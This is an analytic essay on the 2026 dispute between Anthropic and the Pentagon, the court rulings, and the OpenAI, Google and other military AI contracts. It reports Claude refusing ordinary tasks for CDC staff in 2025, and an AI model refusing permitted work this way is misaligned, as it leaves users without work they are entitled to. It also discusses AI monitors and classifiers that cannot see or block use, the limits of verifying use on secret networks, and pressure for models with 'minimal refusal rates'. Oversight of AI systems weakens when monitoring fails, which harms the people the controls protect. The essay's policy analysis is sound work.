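Anthropic's argument about surveillance starts from a gap in American law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. Government agencies have interpreted the ruling as not applying to records that a data broker will sell to any customer. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to search the data for information about Americans. The House passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

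Suppose an agency buys three files. The first records where phones have been, with an advertising number in place of each owner's name. The second lists the websites people visited on the same phones. The third is a marketing list of names and home addresses. A phone that is at one house at night and at one school on weekdays probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house, and the agency can find the name in the marketing list. It can then link that name to the other records from the phone, such as a visit to a clinic, an evening at a union meeting or a week of reading about bankruptcy. Each file was lawful to buy, but the agency could not have learned all this about the teacher from any one of them.

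Removing names does little to prevent it. *Unique in the Crowd* (Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, 2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in the records of 1.5 million phone users.

Ordinary software can join files that share a number, and advertisers have done so for years. A language model can also match records that have no number in common, such as a misspelt name on a petition and a nickname on a forum, and can read and summarise what people wrote. That work used to need an analyst. To use invented figures, if an analyst took two hours over each profile, a city of a million people would keep a thousand analysts busy for about a year. If a model did it for ten cents a profile, the whole city would cost $100,000. Most people were safe from this sort of scrutiny because nobody could afford to apply it to everyone, and that protection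 is disappearing.

Amodei argued in his February statement that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He also privately raised a technical worry with the Pentagon, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

He is right about the gap, but a Pentagon contract may not be the place to close it. Police and immigration agencies have more reason than the armed forces to build files on residents, and a limit in one company's contract does not apply to other companies' models. Congress could restrict the purchases themselves, whatever software an agency uses. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

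If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting the clause. But borderline cases are awkward, since an analyst tracking a foreign spy through purchased records will come across hundreds of Americans and would not want to ask a company whether the search had become "mass" surveillance. Still, the worry about surveillance has some basis, because the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon and has bought some Americans' internet records. Until Congress acts, a contractual limit seems to deserve more respect than the government gave it.

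### An objection to today's models, not to the weapons

Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons is milder than its opponents suggested. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the safeguards needed to oversee such weapons do not exist yet. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but by his account it did not accept.

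This argument, like David Parnas's, is about whether anyone can justifiably trust the software. Google's protesters in 2018 had mostly argued instead that their company should not be in the business of war.

The weak part of Anthropic's position is its remedy, a flat prohibition. This fits an objection about reliability only if the parties also agree what would lift it, and Amodei's statement named no error rate or test that would. The Pentagon could fairly reply that its directive already requires realistic testing and senior review before anyone fields such a weapon, and that its testers should decide when a model is ready. Anthropic could answer that it knows more than the testers about how Claude fails, and that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its directive. A clause allowing the use after agreed tests, whose results both sides could see, would have fitted Anthropic's stated reason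 better.

Neither limit would have kept Claude out of the targeting system that American forces used in Iran. Humans approved the strikes, so the weapons were not fully autonomous, and the people on the target lists were not Americans.

### Why the government wanted no supplier's conditions

Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", which made the government's case easy to dismiss. It deserves better.

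The most basic point is that voters can remove a president who misuses force but cannot remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal. Many more groups wrote in support of Anthropic, among them 149 former judges, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. AFPI argued that officials answerable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. The appeals court agreed on this point, and the majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

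Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argues that a seller who states conditions in advance is not making a military decision, because the buyer can go elsewhere, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This argument is persuasive as long as the buyer has an alternative. But only a few companies can build the most capable models, and if they all adopted the same clause, their managers would in effect be setting rules for the armed forces that no legislature had passed. That had not happened in 2026, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic how many other vendors he had.

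Officials also feared that a supplier's conditions could endanger forces in the field. Michael said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer was a poor one, because a ship's crew facing thirty drones cannot wait for permission from the company.

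Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. He wrote that this made him question whether the company might "cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that he had no objection to the use. No one has produced evidence that the company tried to stop anything. Even so, a commander would reasonably want such questions settled before an operation. AFPI made the general point that a supplier's conditions can create a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

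The last part of the case concerns the models themselves. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Anthropic can't easily dispute this, because it cites unpredictability as its reason for keeping Claude away from weapons. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, so the worry is a reason to test every supplier's models, not just Anthropic's.

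Together, these arguments justify the Pentagon in refusing to buy on Anthropic's terms. Nobody in either case disputed its right to refuse, and the lawsuits were about whether it could do more than that.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws at once. Congress wrote the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, to keep sabotaged parts out of sensitive military computer systems. The other, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018 and is broader. Challenges to decisions under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

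Anthropic won an early ruling in one of its two cases and lost one in the other. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's decision a victory for military readiness, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The final ruling in each case matched the early one.

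| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
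| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts. She reasoned that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. She found no evidence in the record that Hegseth had considered milder measures, as the law required. She also ruled against Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer did not answer yes or no. Anthropic lost on one main point, its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

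The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) dealt only with the 2018 law. Katsas, joined by Rao, used the dictionary sense of "manipulate", skilfully controlling something, and read "deny" as declining to allow something. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the older law, so the two courts do not conflict on what the statutes mean.

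The majority and Lin disagreed about free speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a clause it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Officials in Oppenheimer's security hearing had drawn a similar distinction, saying that they were judging his trustworthiness and not his opinions. Lin was more concerned with Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon. Michael's memo supports her view, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. But he also listed the refusal, and Hegseth's ultimatum had been about the clause. The Pentagon would probably have excluded Anthropic over the clause alone, though doing so may have been short-sighted. The attempted boycott is much harder to explain by the clause alone.

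### Whether Anthropic could have stopped Claude

The two courts also seem to contradict each other on a matter of fact. Lin found that the limits in Anthropic's military usage policy were "purely contractual". The company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and cannot change a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

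Both accounts can be right, because the judges were describing different controls. The contract forbids certain uses but cannot technically block them, whereas training makes Claude decline some requests wherever it runs. The refusals the district court described happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where staff studying diseases used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov refuses fewer requests, but Anthropic trains it too. The majority thought the Pentagon would always need newer versions, not models "trapped in amber", and so would keep depending on Anthropic's training choices.

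That dependence is real, but signing the "any lawful use" clause would not have ended it. A developer can accept the clause and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful request, by design or by accident. Government lawyers came close to making this point when they told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Testing is better protection, and the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before approving it. Anthropic, meanwhile, had no means of enforcing the limits that started the dispute and was relying on the Pentagon to keep its word.

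### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, thought that Anthropic did not meet the 2018 definition either. In that law, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions and extracting data. She concluded from the other items and the law's history that Congress meant the phrase to cover subversive acts done by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

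She also objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the passage. The same reading would cover a company that sells software for 500 users and blocks the 501st, because it too is controlling a product so as to deny its use.

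The majority can answer that the secretary must still find the exclusion necessary for national security, with no milder measure reasonably available. That safeguard looks weak after this case, because the judges accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of working out which contractors' uses of Claude were harmless. The wording of the law gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary". But Henderson explains better why Congress put those verbs together. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

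### Rehearing and removal

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that they probably would, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been publicly reported by early December. The August ruling can also be appealed, so the litigation could last for years.

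The Pentagon has been moving work off Anthropic's products while the case continues. In early March it gave its offices 180 days to remove them, a deadline that passed at the beginning of September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, most of the classified work had moved by then, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon does not seem to have confirmed publicly that the move is complete. Even if Anthropic wins, the courts will not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

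### What a supplier now risks by refusing

As the law stands, a developer that insists on a limit can lose more than its own Pentagon contracts. Hegseth's successors can use the 2018 law to keep the developer's products out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon too, even if everyone agrees its motives are good. They may act first and hear the developer's objections later. Under Lin's ruling, they may not punish a company for criticising them in public or order contractors to cut all ties with it. The difference between being excluded from Pentagon work and losing all business with contractors matters a great deal to a company like Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses. A smaller firm that depends on defence contractors might not survive either penalty.

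Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation. The ruling probably makes other developers less willing to insist on limits, although OpenAI negotiated some terms the same week Anthropic was shut out.

Neither court decided whether the limits were sensible. Lin did not rule that agencies must not use purchased data, and Katsas did not find that Claude was fit to fire a weapon. Congress could settle both questions by statute for every agency and supplier. That would also answer the government's strongest objection, because elected representatives would have set the limits.

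## What the OpenAI, Google and later contracts allow, and who can check them, 2026

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon shut Anthropic out, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google followed in April, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including those two. All eight accepted some form of the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and Google say they still share Anthropic's two red lines, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. How far those red lines restrict the Pentagon depends on a few sentences in the contracts and on whether anyone outside the Pentagon can check that it complies.

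### The terms side by side

OpenAI has published extracts from its agreement, and The Intercept obtained a heavily blacked-out copy through its lawsuit. Google has confirmed its deal but has not published the terms, which were reported by The Information, a technology news site. The public knows little beyond the Pentagon's announcement about the other six agreements, which are with SpaceX (now including xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

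| | OpenAI | Google, as reported | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | Not published |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including through purchased data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance | Not published |
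| Safety stack | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must help adjust filters on request | Not published |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only, according to OpenAI | Classified networks, through Google's programming interface | Classified networks |
| Developer's staff | Engineers on site, with cleared safety researchers involved | Not reported | Not published |
| Remedy for breach | OpenAI says it could end the contract | Not reported; no veto over lawful operations | Not published |

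The contract wording OpenAI has published does not include the cloud-only rule or the company's control of the safety stack, so the public has only OpenAI's description of them. They may be in a section of the February agreement headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. Biddle found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but that proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

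### OpenAI's weapons clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract wording is narrower, as it bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

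Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to command fifty drones that search a valley and attack any tank of a certain type. No American statute requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban does not seem to apply if senior officials approve the weapon under the directive. Skipping the required review would break the Pentagon's own policy and possibly the contract too. The clause therefore mostly turns the Pentagon's existing duties into contractual duties to OpenAI as well. OpenAI could argue that the judgment the directive requires is a kind of human control, which would make the clause stronger, but the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether that is correct.

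The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a person's approval under existing rules. Another sentence, also from the directive, requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses outright and keep the power to enforce the prohibitions. OpenAI described similar limits by citing laws and policies that the government itself interprets, so no supplier could stop an operation halfway through. A defence ministry can reasonably want that assurance, but it also means that OpenAI's published red line on weapons is stricter than the contract clause meant to implement it.

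### The surveillance clause and its amendment

The first version of OpenAI's agreement ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Axios pointed out that this would have left the Pentagon free to use location, web-browsing and financial records bought from data brokers, the same gap in the law that Anthropic had objected to. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercially available data at scale. In *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, The Intercept said she was wrong, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on the practice.

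Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users were boycotting ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Pentagon to rework the contract, and on 2 March the company published new wording. Under it, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, and accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with purchased personal data. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

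On paper, the amendment closes the most important gap in the February text. It also shows that staff and customers could still change a military contract in 2026, at least one that its own signatories had rushed. But several words limit its effect:

- "Intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave out incidental collection, the intelligence agencies' term for information they gather on Americans while pursuing someone else. An analyst could ask a model to trace a foreign spy's contacts and receive summaries of 300 Americans' lives without having set out to watch any of them.
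- The published text does not define "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers from databases it already holds. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about definitions is sound.
- "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Chicago may have no protection under the clause.
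- The sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman reads this as referring back to laws that the Pentagon interprets, which would weaken the ban as an independent promise.

Neither side had formally signed the new wording when Axios reported it, and no signed version appears to be public. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement reflects its restrictions.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Carson doubted that this was in the contract, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. When one questioner asked for the text, Mulligan replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

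At the time, OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, as Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement. But Cyber Command has long shared its chief with the NSA, and readers of the statement might reasonably have expected OpenAI to mention the contract.

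### Does running in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require edge deployment, and its agreement covers only the cloud. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big to embed in something like a drone. A drone that takes instructions from a distant data centre stops receiving them when an enemy jams the link. Cloud-only deployment therefore does make it very hard to use the model in a weapon that keeps choosing targets after losing contact, the kind of autonomy the armies in Ukraine most want.

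But a weapon can be autonomous wherever its computer is. A model in a data centre could receive pictures from drones whose links still work, choose a vehicle and send back the order to attack it. A delay of a few seconds would make this arrangement useless against an incoming missile but not against a parked truck. The model could also choose the targets before launch, or write the recognition software that a small chip on the drone runs.

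The cloud-only rule also doesn't affect targeting software like Maven, which already runs on servers. The hardest questions about AI in Gaza and Iran concerned target lists that people approved, and a cloud model can draw up such lists.

### Does naming today's laws fix them for the contract?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so use of its models must still meet those standards even if the government changes the law or its own policies. Parties can agree to this by naming a dated version of a rule in the contract and stating that later changes don't count.

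The published extracts contain no such statement. The sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but the weapons ban refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", which most readers would take to mean whatever is in force at the time. The surveillance clauses name the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but lawyers routinely use those names for the acts as Congress has since amended them. The part OpenAI has not released may contain firmer wording.

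The question became practical within months, when Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon must keep applying the 2023 version whenever it uses OpenAI's models, even if it applies a looser one elsewhere. That would preserve the 2023 testing rules, which are worth having, but it would not add a requirement for human control, because the 2023 version never clearly contained one.

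Even if the text is fixed, its interpretation can change. Government lawyers can decide that an old statute permits a new kind of search, and they may write that opinion in secret. The two sides can also amend the contract, as they did within days of signing it.

### Can a developer verify what happens on a secret network?

OpenAI says its set-up will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It can run and update classifiers, and it has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. Under the February agreement, the engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations.

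This is more than most suppliers have claimed. OpenAI also said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified networks, including Anthropic's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's models for government also refused some requests and came with classifiers and on-site engineers. But a federal court later found that Anthropic could not see its monitor's scores and that the monitor could not block anything. If OpenAI can see its classifiers' scores and the classifiers can block requests, it has stronger technical controls than Anthropic had, though Anthropic's contract terms were stronger because they prohibited the two uses whether or not the law did.

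A classifier can recognise an explicit request to rank buildings for a strike, but a table of phone locations doesn't show whether the agency bought the data, whether the phones' owners live in Ohio or Iran, or what an officer will do with the answer. To find out, OpenAI's staff would need access to other systems on the network and permission to ask questions. If they found a breach, they could not lawfully describe it to the public or to colleagues who lack clearances, though they could take it to an inspector general or a congressional committee. On-site engineers are also there to make the system work for the officers beside them, which makes it awkward to report those officers.

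A supplier may know little about how the military uses its tools. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether American forces had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's safety stack may block a lawful request. Tillipman calls this an unresolved tension between allowing "any lawful use" and giving OpenAI "full discretion" over its controls. Pete Hegseth's January memorandum told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and those constraints could easily include filters. Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would tolerate the controls if OpenAI had the best models, "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it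 wanted.

The same pressure may extend to contracts with civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

### What a developer can do about a breach

OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, but did not expect to need to. Termination would stop further misuse but would not undo earlier misuse, and OpenAI would first have to find out about the violation.

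A company that thinks a federal agency has broken an ordinary contract must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. The law that governs those claims does not cover "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards to the four developers. A developer with such an agreement has only the remedies it negotiated. If the Pentagon uses a developer's model through another company's platform, as it used Claude through Palantir, some of the relevant terms may be in a private contract between the developer and that company.

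Leaving could also be difficult. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it before they had a replacement. A district judge struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic in August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September. Any developer that enforces a limit against the Pentagon's wishes therefore has to consider whether it will be designated too.

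### Google's deal and the letter against it

eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, quoting The Information, reports that one sentence in Google's agreement deals with both disputed uses. Under it, Google's system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons and choosing targets, and the sentence ends with the phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, relying on the first report, had described the deal as having no such carve-outs.

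The sentence in Google's agreement covers more than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because it mentions target selection, but it is weaker in others. It uses "should not", which in a contract normally expresses a wish, rather than "shall not", which would express a duty. The closing phrase about human oversight may also apply to both uses, in which case the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance supervised by a person. The agreement also says that Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it requires the company to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks.

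Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee at least something about surveillance, whereas Google's did not. He cautioned that terms OpenAI has not published might undermine its assurances. He reads Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University called Google's deal "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

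Some adjustment makes sense for military users, as it did with Claude Gov. But Google has apparently agreed in advance to make such changes on request, instead of keeping the right to consider each one.

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to support national security, and gave as examples logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Most of these are among the least disputed kinds of defence work, but the contract also permits other uses.

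The day before the deal became public, hundreds of Google employees, including senior Google DeepMind researchers and more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google cannot see what people ask its models on a network cut off from the internet, or what they do with the answers, so harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as The Next Web quoted in *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google had proposed contract language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the letter's organisers called it unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on the Pentagon's AI systems, AFP reported in *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

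The signatories were right that a limit nobody can check depends on trust. But their remedy was very broad and would have kept Google's models even from translating intercepted messages or repairing classified software. One organiser asked Google to reject such work "for now", which suggests that better ways to check might have changed some minds.

A DeepMind researcher who has since left the company tried to design those means. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a 25-page proposal with contract language, and a version of it appeared as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. A company that adopted it would do the following:

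- Run targeting and profiling only in the cloud, where it can monitor and suspend use. On isolated networks it would offer only models from which engineers had removed those skills.
- Ask to see the legal analysis behind a sensitive use before accepting "all lawful use", and have a neutral auditor check compliance.
- Refuse to help profile people in the United States from bulk data, purchased or not, unless a judge has approved the scrutiny of that person.
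- Send sensitive contracts to a seven-member review body, normally for no more than ten working days. The body could not block a contract, but all AI staff would learn each year how often the chief executive had overruled it.

The framework exempts defences against incoming weapons, as well as logistics and most intelligence analysis. It is the most detailed published alternative to the 2026 contracts, and the auditor would address the staff's main complaint. The Pentagon would probably object most to sharing its legal analysis, which it often keeps even from Congress. Also, nobody yet knows how to remove a skill from a general-purpose model so thoroughly that it can't easily be restored.

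### Eight companies and one phrase

The agreements announced on 1 May cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for secret and more sensitive systems. Several of the eight companies mainly sell chips or computing capacity, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. DW and other outlets reported seven companies before the Pentagon added Oracle.

Google's reported terms differ from OpenAI's. Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one unnamed company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but this is a guess. xAI reached its own agreement for classified work in February and has not announced any limits on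 it.

With eight suppliers, the contract with the weakest limits may matter more than the one with the strongest. If OpenAI's filters block an officer's request, the officer may be able to send it to another company's model on the same network.

### The document about "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon gave The Intercept a version of OpenAI's contract that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It was labelled P00003, and a separate page showed that OpenAI and the government had both signed an agreement to a version with that label on 6 February.

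OpenAI says the document was an early draft. Its spokesperson said the company had rejected the language, the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and the final contract did not include it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one later. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the government has produced the correct version.

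OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, since government offices do release the wrong file. The Pentagon's denial is less complete, because the word "active" leaves open whether the phrase was in force for three weeks in February. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. How a developer responds to that request may affect the model's behaviour more than any clause on permitted uses, because contract terms don't restore a refusal that engineers have trained out of the model.

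### OpenAI's July principles

On 8 July OpenAI published *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, a five-page document that also covers its existing Pentagon work. The company had held listening sessions with staff and brought in David Kris, a national security lawyer, for independent advice. OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade the law or oversight.

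On weapons, the principles are more permissive than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which was "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Under the principles, appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, where and for how long the system may operate, and the constraints on its use. The fifty drones in the valley could meet this test. Targeting is also "not categorically disallowed", though software that automates much of it needs closer review. OpenAI declined to distinguish offensive from defensive operations, because the same capability can serve both.

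OpenAI says its February restrictions are consistent with the principles. The principles are consistent with the contract's weapons clause, but hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the red line. The new position is close to Directive 3000.09, and it at least makes clear what the company will accept.

Elsewhere, the principles go further than the contract. Human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI says it will consider whether reviewers have time to assess a system's output. This addresses the case of the officer who approves a name every 20 seconds, which the contract does not mention. The surveillance rule protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, not only US persons, and prohibits using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. However, it prohibits "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it may allow a programme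 that officials have authorised and limited in some way.

OpenAI also commits not to deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". It accepts that it may see little of some sensitive work and wants government overseers to check that work, using audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants it. This is more realistic than its claim in February that it could verify compliance by itself.

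The principles bind only OpenAI, which can change them. The company compares their development to common law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones, but it has promised to share those decisions only with its own staff. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether it follows its precedents.

### Rules that Congress could make

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and the next secretary of defence or chief executive can renegotiate them in private. OpenAI itself says that elected governments should answer the biggest of these questions and that it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

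Congress first needs to know what the contracts contain. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 23 March about the need for meaningful constraints on military AI. She wrote again on 6 July, complaining that the Pentagon had still given no details beyond "lawful operational use". She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical, whether they allowed incidental surveillance, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. She wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. No reply appears to be public.

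Even willing officials may find her questions hard to answer. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* doubts that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems, and notes that the department has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing harm to civilians.

Several members of Congress introduced bills in the spring and early summer. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed offered one on 8 June, and Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had proposals of their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text, with large parts of Kelly's, into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law and require that:

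- operators can supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- testers show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- the Pentagon keeps a central file of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

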